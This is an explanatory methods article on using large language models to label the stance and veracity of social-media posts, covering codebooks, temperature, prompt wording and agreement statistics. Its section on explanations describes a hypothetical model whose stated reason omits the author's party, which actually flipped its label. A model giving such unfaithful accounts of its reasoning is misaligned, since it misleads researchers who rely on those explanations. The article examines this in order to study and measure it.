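# Large language models as annotators of social-media posts: agreement with human coders and the faithfulness of their explanations

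## What a language model produces when it labels a post

Text annotation means attaching labels from a fixed list to pieces of text, so that a researcher can count them or a platform can act on them. For decades, students, experts and paid online workers did this by hand. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a post and written instructions, it can now return a label. An LLM used this way is called an LLM annotator.

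Research on social media often uses two labels, stance and veracity. Stance is the post's position on a named target, which can be for, against or neutral. Veracity is whether the factual claim in a post is true, judged against facts outside the post as well as its text. Many researchers also ask the model for an explanation, a sentence or two of free text giving the reason for the label.

A language model produces all of this output by one procedure. Given a prompt, here the instructions and the post, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) compare this procedure to a very large logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a category from a set of measurements. The label is a probable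 continuation of the prompt, and they point out that it may not be correct. Researchers usually run the model at zero temperature, which makes it always pick the most probable next token instead of drawing at random.

### One post about a car ban

Suppose a research team is studying a city's plan to ban petrol cars from its centre. The team has collected several thousand posts and wants to know how many oppose the plan, and how many pass on false claims about it. One of them reads:

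> What a gift to our shopkeepers. Norwell banned petrol cars and a third of the shops in its centre closed within a year. Can't wait!

The team has also kept a line from the author's profile: "Proud member of the Motorists' Party". (Norwell and the party are as invented as the project.)

For stance towards the ban, the right label is *against*. A model might explain, "The author is being sarcastic. 'Gift' and 'can't wait' mean the opposite of their literal sense, and the closed shops serve as a warning." For veracity, suppose Norwell's business register shows that one shop in twenty closed in the year after its ban. The right label is then *false*, and the model might explain, "Official records put closures at about 5%, far below a third."

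Taken literally, the author's own remarks in this post are cheerful, so a program that measured only tone could easily label it as support. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, gives a real example of tone and stance differing: "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" expresses a positive feeling but a negative stance toward Trump. The target matters as much as the tone. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, stress that annotators must judge a post against a target chosen in advance, which the post may never mention. If the team had chosen the city's shopkeepers as its target, the label for the Norwell post would probably be *for*.

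### Where the answer lies

For stance, most of what an annotator needs is in the post. Under Burnham's definition, a text expresses a stance when a human reader who has the relevant context would infer that stance from it. Readers make such inferences all the time.

The qualifier "most" is needed because annotators may not all know the context of a post. Burnham discusses two tweets from the dataset of Mohammad and colleagues, both supporting the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision. One is labeled *against* Donald Trump and the other *neutral*, probably because only some of the annotators knew of Trump's quarrel with the network. Similarly, a post reading only "Norwell says hello" would mean nothing to someone who had not followed the argument about the ban.

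A stance label also records how a post reads, which can differ from what its writer meant. *iSarcasm* (2019) presents a collection of tweets that their own writers labeled as sarcastic or not, because readers can miss sarcasm that a writer intended.

Judging veracity, by contrast, requires evidence from outside the post, whether the annotator is a human or a machine. If Norwell's register had shown a third of the shops closing, the correct label for the same post would be *true*. Some early fact-checking systems tried to work from the claim alone, but Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) object in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that such surface patterns cannot identify well-presented misinformation. An LLM can draw on what it learned in training, or on documents that somebody supplies or a search tool finds.

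Even when a model has evidence, its veracity label means less than it seems to. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for automated systems, because these systems often assume the evidence is reliable. Some sentences are neither true nor false. "What a gift" is an opinion, and the American fact-checking site PolitiFact does not check opinions. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), the site also allows some hyperbole in political speech, so a checker would have to decide whether "a third" is meant literally or as an exaggeration. PolitiFact bases its rulings on the information available when the person made the statement, so a model that uses later information may disagree with the checkers without either having made a mistake.

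### Codebooks and reference labels

Before labeling begins, the team writes a codebook of definitions and rules that coders, human or machine, must apply. Fang and colleagues describe it as the link between a theoretical concept and an instruction, and it later becomes the main part of the prompt. For the car ban, the codebook might tell coders to label sarcasm by its evident meaning and not to count a complaint about the start date as opposition to the ban.

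The codebook also has to define *neutral*. Mohammad and colleagues gave their annotators one option for tweets that show a neutral attitude and another for tweets that offer no clue. Less than 1% of tweets fell under the first option, so the researchers merged the two into "neither". A model whose prompt offers only *neutral* will mix balanced posts with irrelevant ones unless the codebook specifies how to label irrelevant ones.

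Reference labels, often called gold labels, are the human labels that researchers score the model against. They come mainly from crowd workers, trained coders or professional fact-checkers, and matching one group's labels does not mean the same thing as matching another's.

Crowd workers are people who do small paid tasks online, usually with brief instructions. Mohammad and colleagues had at least eight of them answer each question. The researchers had labelled about 5% of the tweets themselves, mixed these in unmarked, and excluded any worker whose accuracy on them fell below 70%. They kept a tweet only if at least 60% of its annotators agreed on its stance, which ruled out 28% of the tweets. Labels like these record how ordinary readers interpret a post, but only for posts on which most of them agree, so a model scored against them faces an easier test than it would on all the posts.

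Trained coders, often students or the researchers themselves, learn a codebook and apply it. The team can choose whether coders give their own view of a post (descriptive annotation) or put it aside and apply the view in the guidelines (prescriptive annotation). Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) complain in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that most dataset makers never make this choice. If two coders disagree about the Norwell post under a prescriptive scheme, one of them has made a mistake or the codebook has a gap. Under a descriptive scheme, they may just see the post differently, and their disagreement is part of the data. Crowd workers can work under either scheme, but detailed guidelines take training and time to apply.

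Professional fact-checkers supply many of the reference labels for veracity, and they do more than read the post. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports interviews with ten fact-checkers, who described searching for primary sources, such as court documents and official statistics, followed by review among colleagues. At PolitiFact, a panel of at least three editors sets the rating on a six-step scale from True to Pants on Fire. The middle steps matter because much misinformation is neither wholly true nor wholly false. Researchers who use only two labels must decide where to put "half true", and their choice changes the reference labels even though the facts stay the same.

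When the model's label differs from the reference label, the team cannot tell why from the comparison alone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists three possibilities: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible reading. If a hurried crowd worker took "can't wait" in the Norwell post at face value, an LLM annotator that labelled the post correctly would be marked wrong.

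### Plausible and faithful explanations

A model's explanation needs a different standard from its label. An explanation is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. A faithful explanation of a label therefore names the factors that actually led to it. These terms are usually taken from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, their opinion piece on natural language processing (NLP), credits the distinction to Herman and to Wiegreffe and Pinter.

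The model's explanation of the Norwell post is plausible because it identifies the right words and the sarcasm, and it supports a label that the team's own coders would choose. Suppose the team then changes only the profile line, to "Proud member of the Green Party", and the label flips to *for*, with a new explanation: "The author welcomes the plan and can't wait for it to start." The change in the profile line caused the label to flip, but neither explanation mentions that line.

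Omitting the author's party is itself misleading. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) observe in *Walk the Talk?* that an explanation listing only some factors implies that the others had no influence. A reader of the original explanation would therefore conclude that the author's party played no part.

A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces a label, by generating one probable token after another. It has learned from text in which people give sensible reasons for what they say, but nothing in this process checks whether its reasons match the computation that produced the label.

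Whether the model was wrong to use the party line in the author's profile depends on the codebook. Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to judge from the text of the tweet alone, and under that rule the label is right only by luck. Burnham's definition allows context, and a human coder who knew the author's party might well use it to decide whether a post was sarcastic. The explanation is unfaithful under either rule because it omits the party line. That omission could also spoil the study. If the team reports that supporters of the Motorists' Party oppose the ban, the finding may partly reflect the model's use of party to label the posts.

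Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. People can only judge whether it convinces them. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility as a separate dimension. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust it, even though all its explanations would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and would rather have researchers measure how faithful it is.

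### Three questions to keep apart

The team can now ask whether the model gives the same label when it gets the same post again, whether that label matches the reference label, and whether the stated reason is the real one.

Whether a label is repeatable, whether it is correct and whether its explanation is faithful are separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. If the model labels the Norwell post *for* in all of a hundred runs because "gift" and "can't wait" push it that way, the label is perfectly repeatable and always wrong. In the case of the altered profile line, the original label was right, and could have been right on every run, but the explanation left out what had tipped it. Conversely, the explanation "*for*, because 'can't wait' expresses enthusiasm" may accurately describe how the model reached a wrong label. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want reference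 labels kept out of tests of faithfulness, because wrong outputs have causes too, and a researcher may want to know those causes most of all.

Of the three, researchers know best how to check the match with human labels. They label a sample by hand and compute how far the model agrees with it, preferably with a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. LLM annotation spread quickly through the social sciences after 2023, and many of those who promoted it did not ask for even this check. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) prepared for their replication of 37 annotation tasks by reviewing 93 papers from January 2022 to March 2025 that tested LLMs on social-science tasks or gave advice on using them. Of these papers, 85 (91%) recommended LLM annotation, some only under certain conditions, and 8 advised against it. Of the 85, 48 (56%) disregarded validation.

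The sample may lean towards enthusiastic papers, because the search terms included "benchmark" and "outperform", and Baumann and colleagues dropped papers with fewer than three citations a year. But many of the 48 papers did report a model's score against an existing dataset. They appear to omit the advice to check the model again on the reader's own posts, with the reader's own codebook.

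## Running the model at zero temperature

A team can set the temperature to zero to try to get the same label each time the model labels a given post. This removes random sampling but not every source of variation, and several of the newest models no longer accept the setting.

### From scores to a label

Another post from the car-ban project reads, "Petrol cars out of the centre by March. Has anyone told the plumbers?" The writer may oppose the ban or only be complaining about the start date, which the codebook does not count as opposition.

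Behind the probability of each possible next token is a score, which Fang and colleagues describe as a weighted sum of features that the model has computed from the text. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

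To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that each label is a single token and that all other tokens have negligible probability. For the plumbers post, *against* scores 2.0, *neutral* 1.8 and *for* 0. At $T = 1$, the three exponentials are 7.39, 6.05 and 1, which sum to 14.44, so *against* gets 7.39/14.44, or 51%. At $T = 0.2$, the formula first divides each score by 0.2, which gives 10, 9 and 0. This widens the gap between the top two labels from 0.2 to 1, which increases the share of *against*.

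| Temperature | *against* | *neutral* | *for* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero, and programs take the highest-scoring token instead.

The plumbers post therefore gets *against* every time. A post on which *against* scored 8 instead of 2 would also get the same label every time, and even at $T = 1$ it would get that label 99.8% of the time. The team cannot tell from the label alone which of the two posts was a close call. If the team had a hundred posts like the plumbers one, it would count a hundred opponents of the ban from a zero-temperature run, even though *against* scored barely higher than *neutral* on each post.

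If the software reports token probabilities, the team can read them directly. Otherwise, the team can have the model label the post repeatedly at $T = 1$ and count how often it gives each label. Either way, the team learns how close the model's choice was, which may not match how divided human coders would be.

### The early evidence on repeated runs

The preference for low temperatures dates from the first studies of ChatGPT as an annotator. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo the codebooks they had written for their research assistants. The model labelled each tweet or news article four times, twice at temperature 1 and twice at 0.2, with a new chat session for every text. The paired runs agreed on an average of 91% of labels at temperature 1 and 97% at 0.2. Accuracy did not seem to fall at 0.2, so they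 suggested the lower value for annotation, though they did not test zero.

They also compared these figures with agreement between humans, which was 79% for trained annotators and 56% for crowd workers. That comparison favors the model, because the human figures come from pairs of different people, while two runs of ChatGPT are more like one person doing the job twice. *Prompt Stability Scoring*, a set of slides on testing prompts, likewise compares rerunning a model to intra-coder reliability, the consistency of a single coder.

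Other researchers used a temperature of zero from the start. In *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) reviewed twelve early studies, some of which did not report a temperature. Two of them, the one by Gilardi and colleagues and one by Törnberg, had compared 0.2 with 1. Two more had used zero throughout to get consistent, reproducible results, and Pavlovic and Poesio did the same in their own experiments. Given the softmax formula, it was sensible to extrapolate from 0.2 to zero, but the two comparisons had not tested zero itself.

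In *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification*, Bilal, Nakov and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to judge whether a short explanation showed a rumour to be true, false or unverified, or was irrelevant to it. They ran a pilot three times, and at temperature zero the results were 100% consistent. This is encouraging, but three runs would easily miss a rare change, and the model was judging explanations of rumours rather than labelling posts.

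### Why the output can still change

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from an AI company, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding the 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of these rounded additions for every token.

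The order of those additions depends partly on how busy the server is. A shared server groups requests from many users into batches, and the batch size affects how the chips divide the work. The plumbers post may therefore get very slightly different scores at a busy hour than at a quiet one. Thinking Machines regards this as the main reason zero-temperature output varies, and rejects the more common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

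To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to software that keeps the order of additions the same for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. The new software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26.

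These answers were 1,000 tokens long, but a label is only a few tokens. Rounding can change a label only if the top two scores are almost tied. It probably wouldn't change the label for the plumbers post, where the gap is 0.2, but it might if the gap were 0.001. An explanation has many more words that rounding could change, and once one word changes, everything after it may change too. The team's explanations are therefore likely to vary between runs much more readily than its labels, unless the model writes a long text before it gives the label.

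Rounding is a small problem compared with a change of model. Fang and colleagues warn that companies may alter their cloud models without telling users, and that researchers may be unable to recover the older version. Using a dated snapshot helps, as Bilal and colleagues did with a version of ChatGPT from 1 March 2023 that was not due to receive updates. But snapshots eventually expire. The AWS page *Claude Fable 5.1* describes a model launched on 1 September 2026, which Amazon's cloud service promises to keep only until 1 September 2027. Anyone who tries to replicate a study after that date may find the model gone.

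A team can avoid this by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose files are public. Even then, a different chip or software version can produce slightly different scores.

### Models that no longer accept the setting

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and several of these "reasoning models" do not let users choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature from their requests, and some values produce an error. Both models always reason before answering, though developers can adjust how much through a five-level "effort" setting. For the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, AWS specifies that the temperature must be 1 or left unset. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, has the same restriction, according to an error message that a user posted in the OpenAI forum thread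 *GPT-5 models*. GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature only when its reasoning is switched off.

An ignored temperature setting is harder to notice than one that causes an error message. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that a temperature set for that model "will be ignored". A team could ask for zero, receive several thousand labels without any warning, and report in good faith a temperature that was never used.

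With a reasoning model, the softmax example describes only the last step, choosing the label. Before that, the model samples the tokens of its reasoning, usually at a temperature well above zero. The reasoning may focus on the plumbers' livelihoods in one run and on the March deadline in another, so the labels' scores can differ between runs.

A team that wants to use zero temperature can still choose an older model or an open-weight one. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still referred to requests in which users set the temperature for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whoever runs an open-weight reasoning model can choose its temperature. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested three such models and three other open-weight models, and left each at its default temperature, between 0.6 and 1.

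Alternatively, the team can accept the randomness and measure it by labeling each post several times, keeping the most common label, and recording how often each label appears. This costs more, but it reveals close calls that a single run at temperature zero would hide. The team should also set the effort level explicitly. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a team that switches between them without specifying a level changes both the model and the effort level.

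### Rewording the prompt

Even at zero temperature, a label can change when the prompt is reworded. A model may give a post the same label in a hundred runs of "Label this post's stance towards the ban" but a different one when asked "Where does this post stand on the ban?" This is because the new wording changes the text the model is continuing, and therefore the scores it assigns to possible next tokens.

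*Prompt Stability Scoring* tests repeating a prompt and rewording it separately. To test repetition, researchers run one prompt over the same texts several times and compute Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The threshold recommended in the slides is 0.8. To test rewording, they paraphrase the prompt with a program called PEGASUS and compute alpha across the versions. With gpt-3.5 as the annotator, stability was high when the concept was clearly defined and low when it was vague or did not suit the data.

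Stability also fell as the temperature rose, in some cases steeply. But this was the temperature of PEGASUS, the model that paraphrased the prompts, and higher values produce looser paraphrases. Some of the fall may come from paraphrases that slightly changed the question.

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, controlled the meaning of the prompts more tightly. For each of two tasks, Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same content, ten formal and ten conversational, and ran them at temperature zero on two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Liu's measure of "inter-prompt reliability" is based on the share of texts to which two prompts give the same label.

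The first task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a person or a place. GPT-4o mini got 80.8% right with its best prompt and 54.6% with its worst. Llama got 75.6% with its best and 39.2% with its worst. GPT-4o mini's worst prompt began by asking what answer someone would expect "if someone asks the following question", and few researchers would have seen that wording as a mistake. On average, GPT-4o mini's labels differed between two prompts for about 29% of the questions. Liu notes that in human coding, disagreement above roughly 20% is usually considered a problem.

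In the second task, which bears directly on veracity, Liu asked the models to rate a sample of 1,200 claims that PolitiFact had checked, 200 for each of its six ratings. Liu reports that the results were much more stable, and argues that the models' factual knowledge anchors their answers, so they give the same wrong rating however the prompt is phrased.

The figures for exact labels do not support this. Two wordings gave the same rating for only 46% to 71% of the claims, so even the best pair did no better than the average pair on the question task. Liu relies on the small variation in these agreement rates between pairs of prompts, which only means that most pairs disagree about equally often.

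The other evidence for stability is that GPT-4o mini scored between 0.755 and 0.770 with every prompt wording on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Such a measure is bound to look steady. If the six ratings are evenly spaced, a program that rated every claim "half true" would score 0.70. The wording of the prompt matters a good deal for a team that needs to know which posts are false.

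Liu's remedy is to run several wordings of the prompt and combine their labels by vote. On the question task, GPT-4o mini's average agreement rose from 0.71 between single prompts to nearly 0.9 between groups of five and 0.95 between groups of ten. Part of that rise probably comes from overlap, since 20 prompts yield at most two groups of ten with no prompt in common, and groups that share prompts will tend to agree. Liu acknowledges that voting cannot correct an error that most of the wordings produce. One person wrote all the prompts, so the differences between real research teams may be larger.

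McLaren and colleagues tested six models on four tasks from political science. They added one of two popular techniques to a standard prompt, either a persona that tells the model it is an expert political scientist or an instruction to think step by step. They scored the results by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the match with human labels, counting rare labels as much as common ones.

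Averaged over the models, neither step-by-step instructions nor a persona made much difference, but individual scores changed a lot in both directions. When the models judged whether speeches in the European Parliament made the effects of climate change seem near or distant, step-by-step instructions raised Llama 3.1's score from 0.57 to 0.64, while the persona cut it to 0.23. On the tone of economic news, step-by-step instructions lowered DeepSeek R1's score from 0.71 to 0.47. The effects of worked examples were just as unpredictable. They raised DeepSeek R1's score on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68, but lowered the average scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that had done best without them.

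In the task closest to stance, models rated on a five-point scale how far speakers in the Council of the EU approved of a proposal. Most models' scores barely changed with the style of prompt. That is mildly reassuring for the car-ban study, although ministers debating a proposal are probably easier to read than sarcastic social-media posts. Some of the variation in scores on the other tasks will be noise, because the models ran above zero temperature and parts of the climate task rested on few sentences. Only about 110 of its 1,037 sentences mentioned environmental impacts. However, noise is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.57 to 0.23.

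### What to fix and record before a run

McLaren and colleagues froze their instructions before testing any model, and they publish a list of what a study should report. Adapted for the car-ban project, with a few additions, it comes to this:

- The model's full name and version, the provider, and the dates of the run. For a model on the team's own machines, add its size, the software and hardware, and any quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory).
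- The complete prompt, including system instructions and any worked examples, with a note of how the team chose them. If the team tried other wordings, it should keep those and their results too.
- The order in which the prompt lists *for*, *against* and *neutral*. The list is part of the text that the model continues, so changing the order can change the scores.
- The output format, and what happens to answers that break it. McLaren and colleagues asked for a single value in a fixed format, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 often returned far more text than that.
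- The temperature or effort level, and any limits on which tokens the program may draw (usually called top-p and top-k). The team should check that the service applied these settings.
- The seed, if the software accepts one. This is the number that starts the random draw, so it matters only above zero temperature, and it does not prevent differences caused by rounding.

A small number of repeats can easily mislead. At temperature 1, the plumbers post has a 51% chance of being labelled *against* and a 42% chance of being labelled *neutral*, yet three runs would all give the same label about one time in five. The team would then mistake a close call for a clear case. Ten runs would all agree only about once in 700 tries. Labelling several thousand posts ten times each may cost too much, but the team can do it for a random sample of a few hundred and use the results to estimate how many of its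 labels are close calls.

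## Measuring agreement with human coders

Repeatable labels can still be wrong, so the car-ban team checks them against human judgement. It draws 200 posts at random and has a trained coder label them without seeing the model's answers. Suppose the team only wants to know which posts are *against* the ban and therefore merges *for* and *neutral* into *not against*.

| | Model: *against* | Model: *not against* | Total |
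|---|---|---|---|
| Human: *against* | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Human: *not against* | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

### Three scores from one table

Percentage agreement is the number of posts with matching labels divided by the number of posts, here (6 + 170)/200, or 88%. A program that labels every post *not against* without reading any of them would agree with the coder more often, on 180 posts, or 90%.

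Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if the coder and the model each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The coder labels 10% of posts *against*, and the model labels 8%. By chance, both would choose *against* for 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of posts and *not against* for 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8%, so $p_e$ is 0.836. Kappa is then 0.044/0.164, or about 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, which is also the score of the program that doesn't read the posts.

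Macro F1 treats the human labels as correct and scores each class separately. Precision is the share of the model's *against* posts that the coder also marked *against* (6 of 16, or 38%). Recall is the share of the coder's *against* posts that the model found (6 of 20, or 30%). F1 combines them in an average that stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

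This gives an F1 of 0.33 for *against*, and the same method gives 0.93 for *not against*. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.63. That score is less impressive than it looks, because the program that reads nothing gets 0.47.

For a study of opposition to the ban, the most important number is the recall of 30%. The model missed 14 of the 20 opponents, but its total of 16 is still close to the coder's 20 because it also mislabelled ten other posts as *against*. The team has no reason to expect the two kinds of error to offset each other as closely in a subset such as posts by shopkeepers.

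### When to use Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa works for two coders who have both labelled every post. Krippendorff's alpha also handles three or more coders, posts that some coders skipped, and labels with an order. Its general form is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed within posts and $D_e$ is the disagreement that the overall label frequencies would produce by chance. For the table above, alpha is also about 0.27, so the team gains nothing by switching.

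Alpha is more useful when there are three ordered labels, because it can treat *for* versus *against* as a worse disagreement than *neutral* versus *against*. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, had four graduate students label 40 statements from online policy discussions as opposing, neutral or supporting. Alpha was 0.56 when it took the order into account. Fleiss's kappa, another chance-corrected score for several coders, ignores the order and was only 0.40 on the same labels. Most of the students' disagreements were therefore between neighbouring labels.

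Chance-corrected scores can be low even when coders rarely disagree. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three coders labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In one task, on commercial issues, pairs of coders agreed on 90% of the texts, but alpha was 0.37 because few texts belonged to the category. Both scores are correct, and publishing the full table lets readers calculate whichever they prefer.

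### How much 200 posts can show

Another random sample of 200 posts would give different scores. The 95% intervals below show roughly how much the scores would vary, both for the team's table and for a sample of 100 posts with the same proportions.

| Score | Value | Interval with 200 posts | Interval with 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 88% | 83% to 92% | 80% to 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
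| Recall for *against* | 30% | 15% to 52% | 11% to 60% |

Recall is so uncertain because it is calculated from only the 20 posts that the coder marked *against*. With 100 posts, there would be ten, and the team could not rule out that the model was labelling at random. If the model had labelled one more of those ten posts correctly, kappa would have risen from 0.27 to 0.36.

The team would have to label about 1,000 random posts to find 100 opponents on whom to measure recall. It could label fewer if it checked a larger share of the posts that the model marked *against* and then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

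### The categories change the score

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied what happens when users of X ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether a post is true. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, classify the verdict in each of Grok's replies as *true*, *false*, *mixed* or *declined*, without having to judge the posts itself. (The section on veracity covers how often Grok is right.) Two humans coded 100 randomly chosen replies in the same way.

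| Pair | Agreement, four categories | Kappa | Agreement where both chose *true* or *false* | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 and coder 2 | 84% | 0.76 | 98.6% of 72 replies | 0.97 |
| Coder 1 and Claude | 74% | 0.60 | 97.1% of 68 replies | 0.94 |
| Coder 2 and Claude | 74% | 0.61 | 95.5% of 66 replies | 0.91 |

Claude's agreement with the humans is 74% when all labels are counted and about 96% when the comparison is limited to *true* and *false*. Claude and coder 1 disagreed on 26 replies. In two of these, one chose *true* and the other *false*, while the other 24 involved *mixed* or *declined*.

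The coding instructions help to explain this. A reply counted as *true* if Grok affirmed the claim with "minor caveats" and as *mixed* if its answer was partial, which leaves much to judgement. Claude chose *mixed* 21 times, coder 2 chose it 19 times and coder 1 chose it 14 times. Wack and Warren trace nearly all the disagreements to this boundary, but some must have involved *declined*. Coder 1 used that label seven times and Claude only once, so it accounts for at least six of the 26 disagreements between them.

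The narrower figure is relevant to the study's main result, the share of posts that Grok judged true among those it judged true or false. Claude hardly ever confused the two, but its use of *mixed* also affects which replies count towards that share. Of the replies Claude coded *true* or *false*, 56% were coded *true*, compared with 61% for each human coder. A reader could not infer this five-point difference from the 96% alone.

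The same thing happens when researchers score stance on a scale. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used three models to rate the political stance of chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and checked 200 of the answers against human ratings. The models' median rating was within one point of the human consensus for 95% of the answers, but on the same side of the issue for only 80.5%. The 80.5% figure is the more relevant one for the car-ban team, which wants to count supporters and opponents.

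### The human ceiling

The fair benchmark for Claude's 74% is the 84% of replies on which the two humans agreed with each other, not 100%. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual humans often depart from the majority label, so even a human would not get a perfect score.

Claude's agreement with each human was still ten points lower than the humans' agreement with each other. All three agreed on 66 of the replies, and the figures for each pair imply that Claude disagreed with both humans on 18, while each human disagreed with the other two coders on eight. Because there were only 100 replies, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 20 points.

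A good model can agree with human coders more often than they agree with each other, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for the agreement between coders. Suppose two coders each label 90% of posts correctly and make their mistakes independently. If there are two possible labels, both coders will be right on 81% of posts and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A model that was always right would agree with each coder on 90%.

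The ceiling may also be low for a reason the team can fix. On one task in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the three coders reached an alpha of only 0.27, so a model could have matched that figure and still produced labels of little use. The researchers then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the coders rose to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the humans. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the more detailed instructions.

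### Leaving out one coder at a time

A team with at least three coders can compare the model directly with a human. The team sets aside one coder's labels, treats the other coders' labels as the standard, and checks whether the model or the held-out coder matches that standard more closely. The team repeats this for each coder.

Goyal and colleagues held out each of their four students in turn and compared that student's labels and GPT-4o's with the average of the other three. The labels ran from 0 for opposing to 2 for supporting, and the 40 statements gave 160 comparisons. GPT-4o was closer to the average in 36, the held-out student was closer in ten, and 114 were ties. GPT-4o therefore tied or beat the student in 150 comparisons (94%), but most of these were ties. The comparisons also overlap, because each statement appears four times. Counted by statement, GPT-4o did better on 21, the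 students did better on four, and 15 were ties.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o predicted the students' average view at least as well as a single student did. It is weaker evidence that the labels were right, since all four students agreed on only 15 of the 40 statements. Using an average as the standard can also reward a label that nobody chose. If the three remaining students answer 2, 2 and 0, their average is 1.33, and a model that answers 1 (neutral) is closer to that average than a held-out student who answers 2. This was probably rare, because most of the students' disagreements were between neighbouring labels.

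*Value Alignment* reports a similar comparison on social-media posts.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compared a model's ratings of the personal values expressed in 4,503 posts from X with existing ratings by at least four people per post. The model's typical error against the human average was 1.45, while a single person's error against the average of the others was 1.74. A small part of the model's advantage may arise because its ratings were compared with an average that included one more person and was therefore less noisy.

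### The alternative annotator test

No rule says whether a macro F1 of 0.63 is good enough to replace a human coder. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. For the car-ban team, it would work like this:

1. At least three coders label the same random sample of 50 to 100 posts, and so does the model.
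2. The team sets aside one coder, Ana. For each post, it works out what share of the other coders chose the model's label and what share chose Ana's.
3. It calculates $\rho^f$, the proportion of posts on which the model's share is at least as high as Ana's, and $\rho^h$, the proportion on which Ana's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
4. It uses a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
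5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every coder, and adjusts the results because several tests bring several chances of a false positive.
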